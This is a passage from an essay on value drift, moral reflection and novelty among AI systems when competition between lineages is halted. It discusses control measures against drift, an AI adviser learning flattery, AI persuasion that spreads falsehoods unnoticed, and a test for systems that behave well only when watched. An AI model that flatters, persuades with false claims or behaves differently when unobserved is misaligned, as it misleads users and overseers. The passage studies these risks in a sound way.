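Stored software can have a far lower error rate than that. The simplest form of error correction keeps several copies of each bit and uses the majority value. If each copy has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in 100 million. Calculations can use the same method, with several machines doing each part and passing on the most common answer. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, the extra hardware needed to keep the error rate constant grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations,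 so even very large calculations are manageable.

These methods work if errors are independent. A meteor that destroys a computer destroys every copy stored on it, so an institution would keep copies in many places far apart. It would also need to store values as discrete numbers, which nearly all AI systems already do.

Error correction cannot prevent a system from changing through what it learns. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that error correction guarantees a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but does not prevent unwanted changes that result from correct processing. If an AI adviser learns from a million customers that flattery prevents complaints, the computer will store this new habit without error. If a system's values consist of many separate habits and intuitions, as human values seem to, almost anything it learns could shift them slightly.

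Unlike mutation, learning can also push many systems in the same direction. The small model that Soubki and colleagues trained on arithmetic learned to defer to wrong hints. That change was neither rare nor random, and any similar model with the same training would probably have acquired the same habit. If 1,000 lineages all learned from similar customers, they might lose the same value within a few steps. The 37 per cent figure could therefore be much too pessimistic for copying and much too optimistic for learning.

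Values can also decay when models are trained to imitate other models, because small errors accumulate. Suppose the first model scores 90 on a test of honesty, and each new model keeps 99 per cent of the score of the model it imitates. If each model imitates the one just before it, the score falls to about 54 after 50 generations. If every model imitates the original instead, each scores about 89 and the errors don't accumulate, but no model can improve on the original's standard of honesty.

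As a compromise, people could train each model against a written or stored standard and revise the standard every ten generations, after a public debate. Each model would then be only one step away from a standard that somebody had deliberately chosen, and the standard could change as people's views did. An error in a revision could survive, so people would still need to reason well.

### Measures against drift

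The measures proposed in *AGI and Lock-in* differ in what they would do to a good new argument.

| Measure | Effect on random error | Effect on a good new argument |
|---|---|---|
| Digital error correction | Removes nearly all of it from stored files | None |
| Majority vote among copies | Removes most of it if the copies err independently | Accepts the argument only if it convinces most copies |
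| Giving copies the evidence in different orders | Reveals conclusions that depend on the order | Accepts an argument that convinces in any order |
| Frequent resets | Erase whatever went wrong since the last reset | Erase the argument too, unless somebody adds it to the stored version |
| Supervision by copies that have learned less | Catches obvious faults | Blocks it if the supervisor lacks the knowledge to follow it |
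| Refusing to study unsettling ideas | None | Blocks it |

A majority vote protects well against random error. If each of 11 copies has an independent 10 per cent chance of having drifted, the chance that most of them have drifted is only about one in 3,400. But if training has pushed all 11 in the same direction, they will approve the change by a large majority. A vote will also almost always reject an idea that has convinced only one copy in ten, even if the idea is correct. If the copies discussed the idea before voting, a good argument could spread, but so could a misleading one, and the copies' errors would no longer be independent.

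Resets counter drift whether or not it is random. If a value has a 0.1 per cent chance of disappearing at each step, resetting a system every ten steps keeps the chance that it has lost the value below 1 per cent. But the system then cannot hold a view that takes more than ten steps of experience to reach. Resets could also be cruel. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that repeatedly resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might have interests that deserve similar respect.

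An institution could limit this drawback by applying strict measures to only some systems. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a central group of systems could interpret a complex goal, while supervisors check only that the other systems, the workers, intend to follow that interpretation. The workers could then face frequent resets and tests while the interpreters read, argued and changed their minds. This would let the institution prevent drift among millions of workers without freezing the interpreters' values. But the interpreters would have great power, and everyone else's reflection would affect the institution only if the interpreters listened. A single corrupted interpreter would be less dangerous if there were several who had to settle their differences.

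The mouse experiment suggests a refinement to questioning stored copies of old systems. Better tools might make customers happier every year even as the systems became less honest. An inspector could separate the two effects by giving the old and new versions the same tools and tasks.

### What counts as damage to a value

Biologists can call a mutation harmful because it reduces the number of surviving offspring, but that standard doesn't work for values. Bostrom cites research in which university-educated women had 35 per cent lower fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling, yet few people would conclude that a love of learning is a defect.

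Damage is easiest to recognise when a system fails by its own standards. Suppose a medical AI still says that it wants to protect patients' privacy, but no longer recognises that an address can identify a patient. It is failing at its own aim and would presumably welcome a repair. Random errors seem more likely to cause failures like this than to produce a coherent new morality, just as the yeast mutations mostly slowed growth. Ordinary tests of competence should therefore catch much of the random damage.

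A system that pursues a new aim competently is harder to judge. *AGI and Lock-in* lists several signs that such a system has drifted. It may plainly contradict values that its makers stated clearly. A less-informed version of the system, after hearing an accurate summary, may be confident that the system has broken a rule that the less-informed version never wanted broken. Or the system's conclusions may depend on something that should be irrelevant by its own standards, such as which argument it heard first.

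For a society that wants to keep reflecting, the best of these signs seems to be that conclusions change with the order of the arguments, because using it doesn't assume that the old values were right. It would miss a bias that training gave every copy, since all the copies would reach the same bad conclusion in any order. Checking how a less-informed version reacts catches more problems, but it could also block real improvements, as Yudkowsky feared his Last Judge would.

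Sometimes no standard settles whether a value has decayed, because the concepts it depends on have changed. Suppose the original system had a firm rule against killing, and people later learned to restore minds from backups. Its descendants might disagree about whether deleting a mind with a recent backup counts as killing. Neither side would be obviously damaged, and an unchanged copy of the original from before backups existed may be least able to judge between them.

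## Can reflection be trusted without competitors?

If Darwinian competition has been halted and two groups disagree about whether deleting a backed-up mind is killing, neither can win by outgrowing the other, so they have to think and talk. Plans such as the long reflection rely on this process to improve people's values, but it might only lead people to settle on a view that a slightly different discussion would never have reached.

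### Carlsmith on idealised values

One way to define improvement is to say that people should value whatever they would value after ideal reflection. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) calls this view idealising subjectivism. It had been roughly his best guess about ethics, but he came to doubt that it could give people an authoritative standard.

The view works best for simple factual mistakes. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a mindless robot. Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he knew, so he is mistaken by his own standards. Most moral questions are harder because people's values conflict, and anyone reflecting on them has to decide which values take priority.

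Carlsmith also imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She would call the change brainwashing before reading the book and insight afterwards, and it is unclear whether her ideal reflection should include reading it.

Giving everyone full information does not solve the problem. People would still have to decide how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition, and learning the same facts in a different order may lead them to different values. A person who knew everything would also be strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to fill the world with intricate mirror-like machines and cannot explain their appeal to anyone less intelligent. The present Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies, and he cannot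 tell which version of himself is mistaken.

The procedure could instead depend on what each person wants now. Yudkowsky's proposal partly does this, since it asks what people would want if they were more like the people they wish they were. But people are often torn about who they wish to be, and someone who prefers to stop thinking early would never discover that this was a mistake. Asking which procedure people would choose after ideal reflection is circular, because it assumes we already know what ideal reflection is. Bad procedures could also pass this test, since people who have been successfully brainwashed endorse the brainwashing.

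Carlsmith therefore finds no neutral way to choose. He allows that many procedures might lead to similar results, or at least agree on some things. For example, almost none of his possible ideal selves would want to spend their resources on eating bricks. But he concludes that people should treat their ideal selves as advisers and must partly create their values instead of discovering them.

If he is right, an authority that leaves every value open to revision still influences which values survive, because somebody has to decide how long people deliberate, what they read and whether they may alter their own minds. The risk of deferring to a procedure is small for people with few firm views and greater for those with deep convictions, who could lose what they care about most to a process that might easily have gone the other way.

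### A discussion as an urn

A model named after the mathematician George Pólya shows how a process can settle without discovering anything. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each ball could stand for a person who holds one of two opinions, and each draw for a newcomer who adopts the first opinion she hears.

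After two draws, the urn holds four balls, of which one, two or three are red with equal probability. For example, the chance of drawing red twice is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. After n draws, the number of red balls is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to n + 1. As n grows, the share of red balls approaches a fixed value in every run, but that value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

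The first draw moves the red share from a half to either a third or two thirds, while the ten-thousandth moves it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. People in a run that settled near 83 per cent red might think thousands of rounds of discussion had confirmed their view, but another run from the same start settled near 12 per cent. So the fact that a discussion has settled is not, alone, evidence that it reached the right answer.

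The analogy with moral argument fails in several ways. A ball's colour does not affect its chance of being drawn, but some arguments are better than others. Suppose each red ball is 10 per cent more likely to be drawn than each blue one. Red's share then approaches 100 per cent in every run, although with such a small advantage this could take billions of draws. If many separate discussions all end up red, something probably favours red, but that could be flattery as easily as good reasoning.

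People can also think for themselves. Suppose one newcomer in ten ignores the urn and thinks the question through independently, and 70 per cent of them choose red. Every run then eventually approaches 70 per cent red, whatever happened early on. This convergence is slow too. After 10,000 draws, the average share has risen only from 50 to about 61 per cent.

Because balls never leave the urn, the model doesn't allow for people abandoning opinions or for a strong new argument overturning an old consensus. It also has no correct colour to represent the correct answers that morality may have. The model is most accurate when people mainly copy one another, so it matters how independently they think.

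### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, doubts that human reflection would stay healthy even if AI systems were obedient. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs that are unlike their training data or that an attacker designed to mislead them. Dai suspects that human values have similar weaknesses and make sense only in a fairly small range of situations. A helpful AI could push people outside that range by giving them new powers faster than their moral thinking can adapt, and a hostile one could search for wrong but extremely persuasive arguments.

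One reply is that explicit reasoning has worked well in a world very different from the one in which humans evolved. Another is that gut feelings can lead people to reject a bad theory, as when someone recoils from a plan for a golden age that requires killing a whole class of people. Dai accepts that reason and feeling check each other, but says they can also fail together, with Nazism and cults as possible examples.

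He also points out that manipulation threatens some people more than others. People who think they have nothing more to learn about morality can tell their AI systems to block any message that might change their minds, but people who are still unsure would give up the chance to learn by doing so. Suppose each of the 100 parties in the earlier arrangement has a 2 per cent chance per ten-year round of closing itself to argument, and closed parties never reopen. Half would be closed after about 340 years, even though no party had gained resources from another.

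Dai's other worry is that AI systems may be poor philosophers. Dai (2019) says in *The argument from philosophical difficulty* that deciding humanity's future requires solving many philosophical problems besides AI safety. People could learn much more philosophy before developing further technology, or they could solve metaphilosophy, which means understanding how philosophical reasoning works, and build that understanding into an AI, but Dai sees no easy option. He adds in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending people against AI persuasion may also require solving metaphilosophy, which could take several decades or more.

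AI systems could plausibly be worse at philosophy than at mathematics because philosophy has no test as objective as checking a proof. Training may therefore reward whatever the judges find convincing. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, discusses whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag behind their technical ability. Another Forethought podcast episode covers whether people could recognise an AI that was better at philosophy than they are, and the danger that rejecting moral conclusions that seem weird to humans could lock in mediocre ones.

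An AI that is good at philosophy might cause a different problem. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that such a system should have moral doubts of its own and should not blindly serve human wishes. A reader replied that some systems could do philosophical research while others act for people. This would limit the research systems' direct power, but people would still have to decide whether to believe their conclusions.

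### Evidence on AI persuasion

The best evidence on how easily AI changes minds comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy, had a text conversation with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations designed to persuade lasted a median of 14 minutes. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

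| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Selected members of the public | Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with practice against the AI | 9.7 |
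| AI | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the top performers could win up to £1,000. In the first two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues assessed 275 people individually, and none had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it lost its lead over the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

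Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants also seemed largely unable to detect falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had made things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

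When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation may do little lasting damage to a person's values, but people who reflect with AI for decades would have thousands of conversations, and the experiments do not show whether the effects would accumulate.

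The experiments also involved paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, mostly about policies rather than fundamental values. Participants talked with one partner at a time, so the experiments did not test what happens when another AI argues the opposite case. A change of opinion is not necessarily a sign of manipulation, since some participants may have learned something true. But they seemed to learn from false claims just as readily as from true ones, which is worrying.

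### When opinions come back as evidence

AI advisers could also distort reflection even if no one is trying to persuade anyone. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) examines a loop in which a model learns its users' opinions and repeats them back, and the users take this as independent confirmation.

In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps receiving fresh but imprecise evidence about it. The AI combines everyone's reported beliefs and broadcasts the result, and people use it to update their own beliefs. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives each person's report and λ₂ the weight that each person gives the AI's. If

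(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

the group becomes confident in a wrong answer. At or below this threshold, everyone's estimate converges on the truth.

This happens because old evidence is counted again each time it travels from the people to the AI and back, which multiplies its influence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If that factor is 1.1, an early error has 117 times its original weight after 50 round trips, while new evidence arrives at a steady rate. With 100 people, the factor passes the threshold of 1 if the AI and the people each give the other's reports slightly more than a tenth of full weight. Qiu and colleagues note that people usually give each opinion less weight in a larger group, so a large population does not necessarily push the factor above 1.

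They also used a small language model to simulate 100 people and an "authority" that read all their opinions and broadcast a summary. On all four topics, taken from an internet debating forum, the group's opinions lost most of their variety and converged near one end of the range. On one topic, the average opinion moved from near the middle of a 0-to-1 scale to about 0.9. Since one small model simulated both the people and the authority, the results may reveal more about the model than about people.

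Their evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed about 838,000 conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT models for a year, measuring the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches to an updated version for which there were enough data. A separate analysis of the most active users found declines on six measures, but only two were statistically significant. Something else may have changed on the dates of the switches, and less variety does not mean that anyone's beliefs became less accurate. The mathematical model gives a good reason to worry, but the data are only weak evidence that the loop already operates.

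### What competition checks

Competition can correct some errors even if the people making them are never persuaded. If two shipping companies disagree about where storms form, the one with worse forecasts loses more ships. The better forecasts can then spread even if the losing company's managers never admit they were wrong. Rivals also have a reason to look for each other's mistakes.

Competition corrects false beliefs only when they harm those who hold or spread them. When parties compete for votes, donations or subscribers, a persuasive falsehood may win more of these than the truth. If checking a claim takes as long as writing it, a persuader who never checks can make claims twice as fast as one who always does, and an audience like the one in Hackenburg's experiments would probably not notice.

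Competition is even less useful for judging values. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* points out that different ways of extending our present moral concepts could give different answers about whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. A country that banned these experiments might lose its drug industry to its neighbours. That would show that the ban was expensive, but not whether sparing the pigs was worth it. Competition may also be a source of moral error. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, by Dale and Saad, examines arguments that treat evolution's influence as a reason to distrust some human values.

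Ending selection would therefore mainly remove a check on factual beliefs. Shipping companies whose fleets were fixed at the same size could still count their wrecks, but they would have less reason to act on the count. Moral reflection needs other kinds of checks, whether or not anyone competes.

### Substitutes for rivals

The parties could have isolated groups deliberate in parallel, which would help to detect luck. If opinions spread as in Pólya's urn, the lowest red share among ten groups would average 9 per cent and the highest 91 per cent. The chance of all ten finishing within ten percentage points of one another would be less than one in 100 million, so such close agreement would be strong evidence that something besides luck had produced it.

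Agreement among groups reflecting on the same question would not show that they were right, because they might all have the same bias or consult the same misleading AI. Forethought's podcast discusses using AI systems with different rules for reasoning and checking whether they reach the same conclusions, which would make a shared bias less likely. If the groups disagreed, comparing their answers would not show which was right, and some might simply have started with different values.

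Varying the order of arguments, as recommended earlier for copies of an AI that might drift, detects undue influence from whatever people hear first. In the urn, runs that begin with a red draw end up two thirds red on average, and those that begin with a blue draw end up one third red. Comparing many groups would easily reveal such a gap. But changing the order does not help if the best argument is missing, or if a text converts its readers whenever they read it, as Carlsmith's novel might. It also does not help if one side overwhelms listeners with 37 claims while the other makes 12. Limiting both sides to the same number of words would reduce that advantage, though a short argument can also mislead.

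Reversible trials test predictions about the effects of a moral change. Suppose some parties propose that AI minds should be free to refuse work, while others expect this to cause shortages. Five parties could try it for ten years and then return to the old rules unless they voted to continue. The trial could expose a false prediction about shortages without letting any party outgrow another. It would miss harms that took longer to appear. Some changes, such as deleting a mind without a backup, cannot be reversed.

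A trial can also change the people who judge it. Carlsmith discusses machines that give users bliss so intense that they come to see it as the highest good. These users would report enthusiastically after a trial, and asking outsiders to judge instead would raise the same difficulty as the overseer in Bostrom's safety pact. A delay before the final vote would help against temporary persuasion, since most of the AI's effect on policy opinions had faded within ten months. It would help much less if the persuader kept trying to influence people during the delay.

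Preserving dissent protects against forgetting, because a minority that keeps its share of resources and its right to speak can remember why it rejected the majority's view and object if the majority's predictions fail. Halting competition makes dissent easier to preserve, since dissenters do not go bankrupt for holding an unprofitable opinion. Dale and Saad favour a related idea, a parliamentary approach to aligning AI. In a moral parliament, delegates for different ethical views bargain over decisions, so a view can keep some influence without winning outright.

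Dissenters cannot reveal an assumption they share with everyone else. A majority can also let them speak and ignore what they say, and some protected views will be wrong. Preserving these views still makes it possible to return to an old one if the reasons for abandoning it turn out to be bad.

If every party used the same AI adviser, a bias in that adviser could pass all of these tests. The parties would need advisers with different training and ways of reasoning, and somebody would have to keep inventing new ones.

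## Can novelty arise without competition?

Companies often invent things because a rival might do so first, so ending competition among AI systems might leave the world short of new advisers, and of new ideas in general. Researchers in evolutionary computing, who breed programs by copying them with random changes, have tested parts of this fear on a small scale. So have researchers in artificial life, who build simulated worlds where programs live, reproduce and die.

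### Novelty search

Most evolutionary algorithms use a fitness function, a formula that scores how close each candidate comes to a goal, and let the highest scorers leave the most offspring. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that this method often fails on hard problems because the necessary steps do not look like progress. For example, someone whose fingers are stuck in a woven finger trap has to push them together before they will come out, but a score for pulling them apart would penalise that move.

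Novelty search ignores the goal. The programmer chooses a way to describe behaviour, such as where a robot ends up, and a measure of distance between behaviours. The computer runs each candidate and compares it with the current population and with an archive of earlier discoveries. Its score is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the candidate's behaviour and μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours. The highest-scoring candidates leave the most offspring, with random changes, and any candidate that scores above a set threshold also enters the archive. The archive makes the search less likely to return to behaviours it has already explored. The computer then repeats the process with the new generation, and checks whether the goal has been reached only to determine when to stop.

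Suppose that earlier robots stopped 1, 2, 3 and 10 metres along a corridor, and that k is 2. A robot that stops at 2.5 metres is half a metre from each of its two nearest neighbours and scores 0.5. A robot that stops at 7 metres is 3 metres from one neighbour and 4 from the other, so it scores 3.5 and leaves more offspring, even if the goal is at 2.6 metres.

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots in mazes with dead ends close to the goal. Small neural networks, which could grow as they evolved, controlled the robots. One version of the algorithm rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, and another for finishing where few others had. A third selected parents at random.

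| What earned offspring | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing near the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Finishing somewhere new | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | Not reported |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 trials of individual robots to find a solution and goal-based search needed 56,334. In the hard maze, novelty search took about 35,000 when it succeeded, while goal-based search usually failed even after 250,000. (Another passage of the paper gives goal-based search four successes in the hard maze instead of three.)

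Random selection comes closest of the three to ending selection, because it gives every robot the same expected number of offspring. It did much worse than goal-based search in the medium maze and about as well in the hard one, so ending the contest to reach the goal was not enough to solve the hard maze. Novelty search solved it but still relied on selection, replacing that contest with one in which more unusual robots left more offspring. *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (2022) describes novelty search as effectively a standard evolutionary algorithm with a different fitness function.

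A second experiment trained simulated two-legged robots to walk. Early robots all fall over, and a reward for distance favours whichever falls furthest. Novelty search rewards each new way of falling until the only way to do something new is to stay upright. Over 50 runs, robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 for goal-based search. The best robot from novelty search went 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 for the best from goal-based search.

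These successes depended on limits to what the robots could do. When the maze was missing two outer walls, a robot could wander into open space and finish somewhere new without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search then had no clear advantage over goal-based search, since any difference could have been due to chance. According to *Particle Swarm Optimization based on Novelty Search* (2022), the method resembles uniform random search over possible behaviours in the long run. It will therefore find mostly dull behaviours if most of the possible ones are dull.

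Novelty search also depends on how behaviour is described. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different places counted as the same. It did much better when they described positions using a coarse grid of 16 squares, although it took about three times as long as with exact positions. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general.

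### The best of each kind

MAP-Elites keeps a goal but makes candidates compete only with similar ones. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, give the example of designing fast robots. The user chooses speed as the measure of performance, and height and weight as the features to vary. The computer divides the possible combinations of height and weight into cells, creates some random robots, and keeps the fastest in each cell. It then picks one of these robots at random, makes a modified copy, and measures the copy's speed, height and weight. The copy goes into the cell that matches its own height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot.

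Robots compete only within their own cell of the map, and each cell holds one combination of height and weight. A tall, heavy robot that moves at 1 metre per second therefore cannot lose its cell to a short, light one that runs at 5. Competition cannot remove a kind of robot, much as equal shares stop one party from outgrowing another. But a modified copy can belong in a different cell from its parent, so one lineage could take over the whole map, cell by cell, while every combination of height and weight survived. A halt on selection among AI lineages would forbid such a takeover, even though the map would look as varied as before.

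Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which searching all the cells together produced better solutions in each cell than searching them separately. One possible reason is that a good solution for one cell may descend from a solution in another, as a fast tall robot might descend from a short one. By analogy, parties that want new ideas should let others borrow and adapt theirs, perhaps at the meeting that ends each round.

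### Passing a threshold

Minimal criterion coevolution weakens competition further. Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, point out that natural evolution has produced great variety and complexity even though organisms only have to survive long enough to reproduce and nothing measures their novelty. They imitate this with a population of maze-solving agents and a population of mazes, where every agent and every maze has to meet a minimum standard. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and of successful routes through them, and the mazes became more complex. The algorithm used no archive and no measure of how much behaviours differed.

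Suppose an agent may reproduce if it can solve at least one current maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one agent can solve it. Solving ten mazes gives an agent no advantage over solving one, but an agent that solves none leaves no offspring, so some selection remains. If a population contains 50 curious agents and 50 incurious ones, and only ten agents fail, all of them incurious, then curious agents make up about 56 per cent of the parents, compared with 50 per cent of the population. Once every agent passes, the threshold favours neither kind, though their shares can still drift at random.

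Hanson's phrase "adaptive enough, relative to its competition" combined surviving with keeping up with rivals, whereas a minimal criterion requires only something like survival. How hard the criterion should be to meet is a separate question, which Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) set out to study in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*. Reproduction is random if everything passes, and the threshold acts much like a contest if almost nothing does.

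A threshold would violate a strict halt if lineages that pass it take the places of those that fail. It could be compatible with a halt if an authority replaced each failed system with an earlier, working version from the same lineage. Other lineages would then gain nothing from the failure, but a lineage that repeatedly produced bad designs would also keep its place.

### Measuring open-endedness

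Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new things. Competition does not guarantee this. In Tierra, a simulated world from the early 1990s, programs competed for space and resources on a virtual computer. Parasites evolved, followed by defences against them, but Lehman and Stanley report that novelty was hard to sustain in Tierra and similar worlds. According to O'Reilly's *Open-endedness*, even algorithms designed for creative divergence, which reward variety, soon stop producing new things.

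A common test of open-endedness comes from Mark Bedau and Norman Packard. The version in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) attaches a counter to each component of an evolving system, such as a genotype (a program's full set of inherited instructions). The counter rises by one for every time step the component exists. If three genotypes have existed for 10, 4 and 1 steps, the diversity is 3, the total activity is 15 and the mean activity is 5. New activity covers only components whose counters have recently become too high to explain by luck. Evolution counts as unbounded if new activity stays positive and total activity keeps growing.

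To find out how much activity luck alone can produce, the researchers run a "neutral shadow" beside the real system. Whenever a program is born in the real system, a randomly chosen shadow program reproduces, and whenever one dies, a randomly chosen shadow program dies. The shadow has the same mutation rate, but a genotype's usefulness doesn't affect whether it spreads. The researchers then subtract the shadow's activity from the real system's.

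Bedau and colleagues applied the test to Echo, a simulated world whose agents gather resources, fight, trade and mate. In some settings Echo showed no more activity than its shadow. In others it kept producing useful new genotypes, but its diversity never grew without limit. Only the fossil record passed, in one data set of 7,111 families of organisms and another of 3,358 families of marine animals. That result is less certain because more fossils are available from recent periods than from older ones, which can make diversity seem to rise.

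Echo's shadows often contained more genotypes than Echo itself, since no selection removed the bad ones. So unselected populations can produce plenty of variety. But they always score zero for adaptive activity, because the test uses shadows as its baseline for chance and counts only novelty that persists better than that baseline. The score therefore cannot show that unselected populations are uncreative.

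Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* describes Geb, a later simulation in which up to 400 agents move, fight and reproduce on a small grid. Geb's shadow, the unselected population, scored lower on every measure, including diversity and activity. A difference in what the two studies counted may partly explain the contrast. Bedau and colleagues counted whole genotypes, including useless ones, while Channon counted parts of the genetic rules that agents actually used to build their neural networks.

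Geb passed the test, and Channon calls it the first autonomous artificial system to do so. Its diversity could not grow much in such a small world, but its useful components kept accumulating activity throughout a run of six million time steps. Channon then looked for flaws in the test and worried most that a shadow drifts away from the system it should imitate. Geb also passed a revised version that addressed this.

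A high score does not mean a human observer would find much of interest. In every run, the first species to dominate Geb turned in circles while trying to fight and mate at the same time. Later species were different, but Channon could not work out what most of them were doing. In one of the twenty runs, an apparently freak mutation left the only surviving species constantly turning and trying to kill, without reproducing or moving forward. *Enhanced POET*, a 2020 paper about a system that invents its own learning challenges, describes measuring unbounded innovation as a problem that still had no satisfying solution.

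Complexity can also rise without selection. Lehman and Stanley draw on a controversial view in biology, associated with Stephen Jay Gould, that complexity increased partly because life began near the minimum and had little room to become simpler. Suppose a lineage's complexity moves one step up or down at random each generation and can never fall below a floor. On average, it will be about 8 steps above the floor after 100 generations and about 80 after 10,000, even though greater complexity never helped it. But unselected change need not be useful, as with the fruit flies that lost fitness when every fertile pair left two offspring.

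### Asking a judge what is interesting

Measuring distance does not separate important discoveries from trivial ones. A robot that finishes two centimetres to the left of every earlier robot has done something new, but few people would care. Some recent systems therefore use a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data, to judge whether a proposed task or discovery is interesting. The model has learned from human writing what people tend to find interesting, so it can reject that robot and keep one that has learned to open doors.

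The judge's taste then limits what the system explores. A model trained only on writing from 1800 might rate a new kind of steam engine as interesting but reject an argument for votes for women as absurd. If the judges come from the population itself, their taste may drift as the population changes. Human reviewers' standards may also drift with the population if they ask AI systems for advice.

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) discusses an ambitious use of open-ended search, in which algorithms would carry out AI research. Such a search would need to be less directed than usual, because it is hard to predict which new method will eventually matter. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that modifies its own code, partly fits this description. It keeps an archive of its variants, so an old version can still become the ancestor of a later one. But it scores the variants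 on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, so it explores many routes towards a goal that people chose in advance.

### Novelty under a halt

These systems show that novelty can arise without a contest towards a single goal, but each depends on a design choice. Novelty search needs a measure of difference, MAP-Elites needs a set of features and a measure of performance, minimal criterion coevolution needs a threshold, and the newer systems need a judge or a set of benchmarks. Without any of these, selection is close to random, and random selection solved the hard maze in 4 of 40 runs.

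A halt on selection among AI lineages can still permit selection among designs within a single party. Suppose one of the 100 equal parties wants a better battery. It can generate a million designs on its own computers, copy the most unusual ones, and discard the rest. The designs compete, but when the search ends, the party still has one hundredth of the resources and one successor. It can then give the best design to all the other parties.

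Equal shares give inventors only a weak incentive, and there is also an ethical problem if the candidates are AI minds instead of battery designs, because discarding minds may harm them. A party could breed and delete a million minds in search of one original philosopher while keeping its share constant, but many people would object.

Random mutation is also a poor model of how AI systems would invent things. A system that redesigns its successor can reason about which changes to try, so without competition it could still be far more inventive than the randomly selected robots in the maze. How much more is unknown, because nothing in the experiments with mazes and simulated worlds could plan.

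### New behaviour and new values

A robot can finish in a new corner without wanting to be there. Even in a system with real aims, new behaviour may serve an old value, as when a delivery company replaces its vans with drones and still pursues profit. *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* is a little more relevant, because it describes a method that evolves objective functions together with solutions. But a robot does not care about the objective function that somebody uses to score it.

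A system seems to have acquired a new value if it gives up other things for it, pursues it in unfamiliar situations, and continues when nobody rewards it. Researchers could test for this by starting with 100 copies of one AI system and giving each the same computing power and exactly one successor per round, so that there is no selection among them. Fifty would spend many rounds reading, arguing and revising their aims. The other fifty would spend the same amount of time learning new skills without discussing their aims.

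The researchers would then give all 100 systems choices that none had faced before, in which the original aims and the new ones called for different actions. For example, a system that claimed it had come to care about animals might have to give up computing time to prevent an animal's suffering. If the first group consistently made such sacrifices and the second did not, the difference would probably come from reflection rather than greater ability. Repeating the choices months later, with no sign that anyone was watching, would help rule out systems that were only trying to please the researchers.

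Another 100 copies could do the same things while competing for computing power. Comparing the two populations would show whether competition produced more or fewer new values. The researchers could also explain each change to a stored copy of the original system and ask whether it endorsed the process, which would help distinguish reflection from value drift.

Rewarding the systems for having new values would be a mistake, because they could earn the reward by inventing strange ones. Novelty search applied to values would also score a rare cruelty as highly as a rare kindness. The party that wants as much suffering as possible would score highest when no other party was like it, and whoever ran the search would need a reason other than novelty to prefer the kindness.

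## Does the answer depend on moral realism?

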